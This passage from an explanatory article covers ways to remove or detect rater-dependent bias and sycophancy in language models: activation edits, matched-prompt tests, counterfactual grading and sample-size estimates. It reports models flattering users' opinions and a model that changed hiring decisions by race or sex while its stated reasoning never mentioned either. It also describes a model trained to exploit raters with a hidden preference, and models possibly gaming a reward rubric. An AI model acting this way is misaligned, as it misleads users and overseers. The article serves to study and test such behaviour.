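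### Remove the trait inside the model

A developer can also let the model read everything and edit its activations. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, did this for race and sex in hiring decisions. As in steering, they took the difference between a model's average activations for texts about Black people and for texts about White people as a direction for race, and found one for sex in the same way. Call such a direction u, scaled to length one, and let b be the midpoint between the two groups along it. The edit replaces each activation v with

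v′ = v − (u · v − b)u.

The product u · v measures where v lies between the groups. After the edit, every activation has the same position b along u, whoever the text describes, and everything at right angles to u stays the same. The researchers applied the edit at every layer and every token.

Telling the models to avoid bias worked in simple tests, but when the prompt included realistic details such as a company's description of its culture, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black over White applicants and women over men. In four open models, the edit usually cut these gaps to under 1 point and always to under 2.5. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, even though the researchers had found the direction using other texts that signalled race more openly. This matters for raters because they seldom state their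 traits.

Setting the component along u to the midpoint lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. A cruder edit, which set the component to zero, left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

Karvonen and Marks edited traits of the applicant rather than the person asking, and treated race and sex as having two values each. Credulity or a wish for approval may be harder to capture with a single direction. *MANCE* (2026) compared the overall direction for sycophancy with the directions that mattered around individual texts, and found average angles of 77 to 83 degrees, where 90 would mean they had nothing in common. The mismatch was much smaller for gender.

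Edits can also damage behavior they weren't meant to change. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), steering a model against sycophancy cut its agreement with plain facts from 100% to 70% under a neutral prompt. Karvonen and Marks also didn't train a model with the edit in place. If knowing the rater's sex still earned reward, training might teach the model to represent it along another direction, and a decoder like Transluce's could help check for this. An edit can also remove information that a good answer needs, for instance to a medical question.

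### Test with matched prompts

None of these protections is certain to work, so a developer needs to check the model's answers, not just its explanations. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or sex changed, and the model never mentioned either one in its reasoning.

In a matched test, a model receives two prompts that differ only in a cue about the writer. *SWAY* (2026) varies the opinion the user leans towards, and *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) adds the user's recent emotional state. In a test of cues about raters, the prompts might differ in emoji, typos or an anxious tone.

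Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, build the comparison into the reward, a method they call counterfactual grading. The grader removes the user's opinion or demographic details from a copy of the prompt, asks the model being graded for new answers, and scores whether the substance changed. The grader uses the altered copy only for this comparison, so the user still gets an answer to their own words.

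The researchers used these scores, along with many others, to choose training examples for three open models. They then asked each model to rate a piece of writing that the user claimed to like or dislike. A heavier penalty on sycophancy made the ratings depend much less on the user's opinion. This held for arguments even though the training had covered only poems and mathematical solutions. Some dependence remained, partly because the grader made mistakes.

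A second experiment used preference labels with gender stereotypes planted in them. Ordinary reward models passed the bias on, while rewards built from the rubric scores mostly did not. The rubric could record that a model treated men and women differently but not which sex it favoured, so the reward had no direct way to learn the stereotype. A similar restriction might keep a reward model from learning which raters like which answers. But both experiments selected from a fixed set of answers, and a model trained with full reinforcement learning might find ways around the rubric.

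The comparison has to be about substance because tone is a misleading sign of sycophancy. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), researchers made human-written replies more receptive without changing their conclusions, and common measures then scored them as more sycophantic.

### How many answers a test needs

Suppose a tester compares how often a model approves an essay when the writer sounds anxious and when the writer sounds confident. If the true approval rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of answers needed in each group is about

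n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates near 50%, the term in square brackets is about 0.5, so detecting a difference of 5 percentage points takes 7.84 × 0.5 / 0.05², or about 1,570 answers per group.

Suppose the model treats only 2% of raters differently, as in the simulations by Williams and colleagues, but changes its approval rate for them by 50 points. The average across all raters then moves by 1 point. Detecting a difference one-fifth as large takes 25 times as many answers.

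| Comparison | Difference | Answers per group |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, modest general effect | 5 points | 1,570 |
| Everyone, when only 2% get different treatment | 1 point | 39,200 |
| The affected 2% alone | 50 points | 16 |
| Each of 50 candidate subgroups, with a stricter threshold | 50 points | 35 |

The last row accepts only a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in each test, to allow for running many tests. Testing all 50 subgroups would take about 3,500 answers in total, compared with 78,400 for the two large groups in the second row. The smaller number is enough only if one of the subgroups is the right one.

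Pairing also reduces the number of prompts needed. The formula treats the two groups as unrelated, but matched prompts contain the same question. If the verdict differs in only 10% of pairs, about 310 pairs are enough to detect the 5-point difference.

Choosing the subgroups is the hard part. A tester can easily think of age, sex and fluency, but may not think of users who like red, a group that Williams's team trained a model to exploit. To find less obvious subgroups, a developer could search rating logs for raters who approve unusual answers, then build matched prompts from the way those people write.
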